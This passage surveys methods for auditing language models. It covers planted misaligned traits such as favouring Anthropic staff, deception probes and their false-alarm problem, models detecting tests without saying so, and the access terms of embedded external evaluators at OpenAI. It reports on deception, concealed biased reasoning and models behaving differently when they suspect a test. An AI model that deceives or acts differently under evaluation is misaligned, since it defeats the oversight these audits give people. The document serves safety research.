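Some tools helped by suggesting inputs that would reveal the hidden behaviour. The model that praised only Anthropic's staff behaved normally with everyone else, so ordinary questions rarely exposed it. One tool let the agent make the model write users' messages, and many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tried questions from people at different companies and found the favouritism. With this tool, it succeeded in 15 of 16 investigations of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another.

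However, most of the planted traits are behaviours, and a model can flatter people or cite invented sources without pursuing a goal. An agent that names the trait has found out what the model does in certain situations, but not necessarily whether it represents a goal and plans towards it. These models may also be easier to audit than one that acquired an objective in ordinary training, because such narrow training changes only a small, readable part of a network's activations.

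Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their tool, which describes activations, on an intentionally misaligned model. Agents that used the descriptions did better than agents that used the comparison methods, and could succeed even without the model's training data. This matters because outside auditors often do not have that data.

### Probes for deception

An auditor could look for deception in a model's activations without identifying the model's objective. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this in 2025, using linear probes to separate deceptive from honest answers.

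Even a probe with a low error rate could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, and the probe flags 95% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones. In a million answers, it would flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones but also 9,999 honest ones, so less than 1% of its alarms would be correct. The auditor would need a second method to check the alarms.

A more basic problem is that nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing which answers are deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have examples they can label with enough confidence. They are interested in strategic deception, where a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. A false statement alone is not enough, because the label depends on what the model believes and intends.

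One difficulty is telling intention from reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may be trying to fool its owner, or may have learned that whining leads to time in the garden. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. They apply the same reasoning to a model that learned to write harsher summaries of loan applications from people of certain nationalities, without mentioning nationality, which would have been penalised. The model may have concealed its reasons deliberately, or training may simply have made it use critical words for those applicants, and the summaries would be the same in both cases. This distinction is close to the one between planning and habit, and it needs similar tests that change the situation.

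Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is trying to deceive. In a test from MASK, a set of questions about honesty, the model has to act as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its posture and expression, as if writing a story. The test's scoring rule would label this answer dishonest, although the model may not have been trying to fool anyone. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also used fictional scenarios, including one in which a model acts as a trading bot and can lie to its boss about using inside information. A probe that does well on such examples may be detecting deceptive characters in fiction.

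A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Asking it to stop role-playing usually worked with the MASK characters but not here. They think the prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was false but not deceptive.

Smith and colleagues think it could be useful to detect statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its intentions, because such statements are easier to collect, though the auditor still has to establish what the model believes. They also consider taking labels from the model's written reasoning. The label is usually clear if the model writes that it intends to deceive someone. But this method would label deception as honest whenever the model didn't write down its intent, so it could not show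 whether a probe detects the cases where one is most needed.

A deception probe trained on role-play might still work on strategic deception, but researchers need reliable examples of strategic deception to find out.

Developers already use internal evidence to watch for unwanted behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says Anthropic considers this more urgent as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

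### When a model recognises a test

All behavioural evidence is weaker if a model can tell that it is being tested. The objectives "behave well" and "behave well in tests" lead to the same actions in every test the model recognises, just as "get the coin" and "go right" did on every training level, so adding more tests of the same kind does not help tell them apart.

Smith and colleagues found that several Google models could often spot artificial tests when asked. They showed the models prompts from MASK and from real users, and asked whether each was likely to occur in deployment. The larger and newer models mostly found the MASK prompts much less plausible. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job whoever wrote a MASK prompt probably had, it often answered AI safety researcher or machine learning engineer. The questions may have drawn attention to how odd the prompts were, so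 these results don't show how often a model notices a test without being asked.

A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where descriptions of its activations suggested that it believed it was being tested, though it did not say so, and other methods supported these findings. An auditor who counted only written remarks would therefore underestimate how often the model suspects a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

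A model can detect that it is being tested without having a hidden objective, since it may behave just as well outside tests. To find out, the auditor has to change whether the model detects a test, for example by using requests copied from real work. The auditor can also suppress the activations that represent being in a test, suppress random directions as a control, and see whether the model acts differently.

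### What outside assessors can examine

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough: models can be aware that they are being tested, serious problems can arise while a company is using an unreleased model internally, and safety also depends on the company's own procedures.

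On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will have different kinds of evidence. According to OpenAI's project descriptions, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire will analyse model internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and correct training. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using saved versions of the model, transcripts from training and tests, and records from the company's monitors. Saved versions could be especially useful for finding hidden objectives, because an earlier version may act differently on inputs where the final model shows no sign of the objective.

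Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will investigate whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether models do this in tests or internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

In the fourth, smaller project, Transluce staff will have six weeks to study how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They can read the unedited reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and review many transcripts from earlier training and tests. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

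These terms fall short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but considers the promise unfulfilled.

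The agreements also limit what the public will learn. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but it cannot do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.
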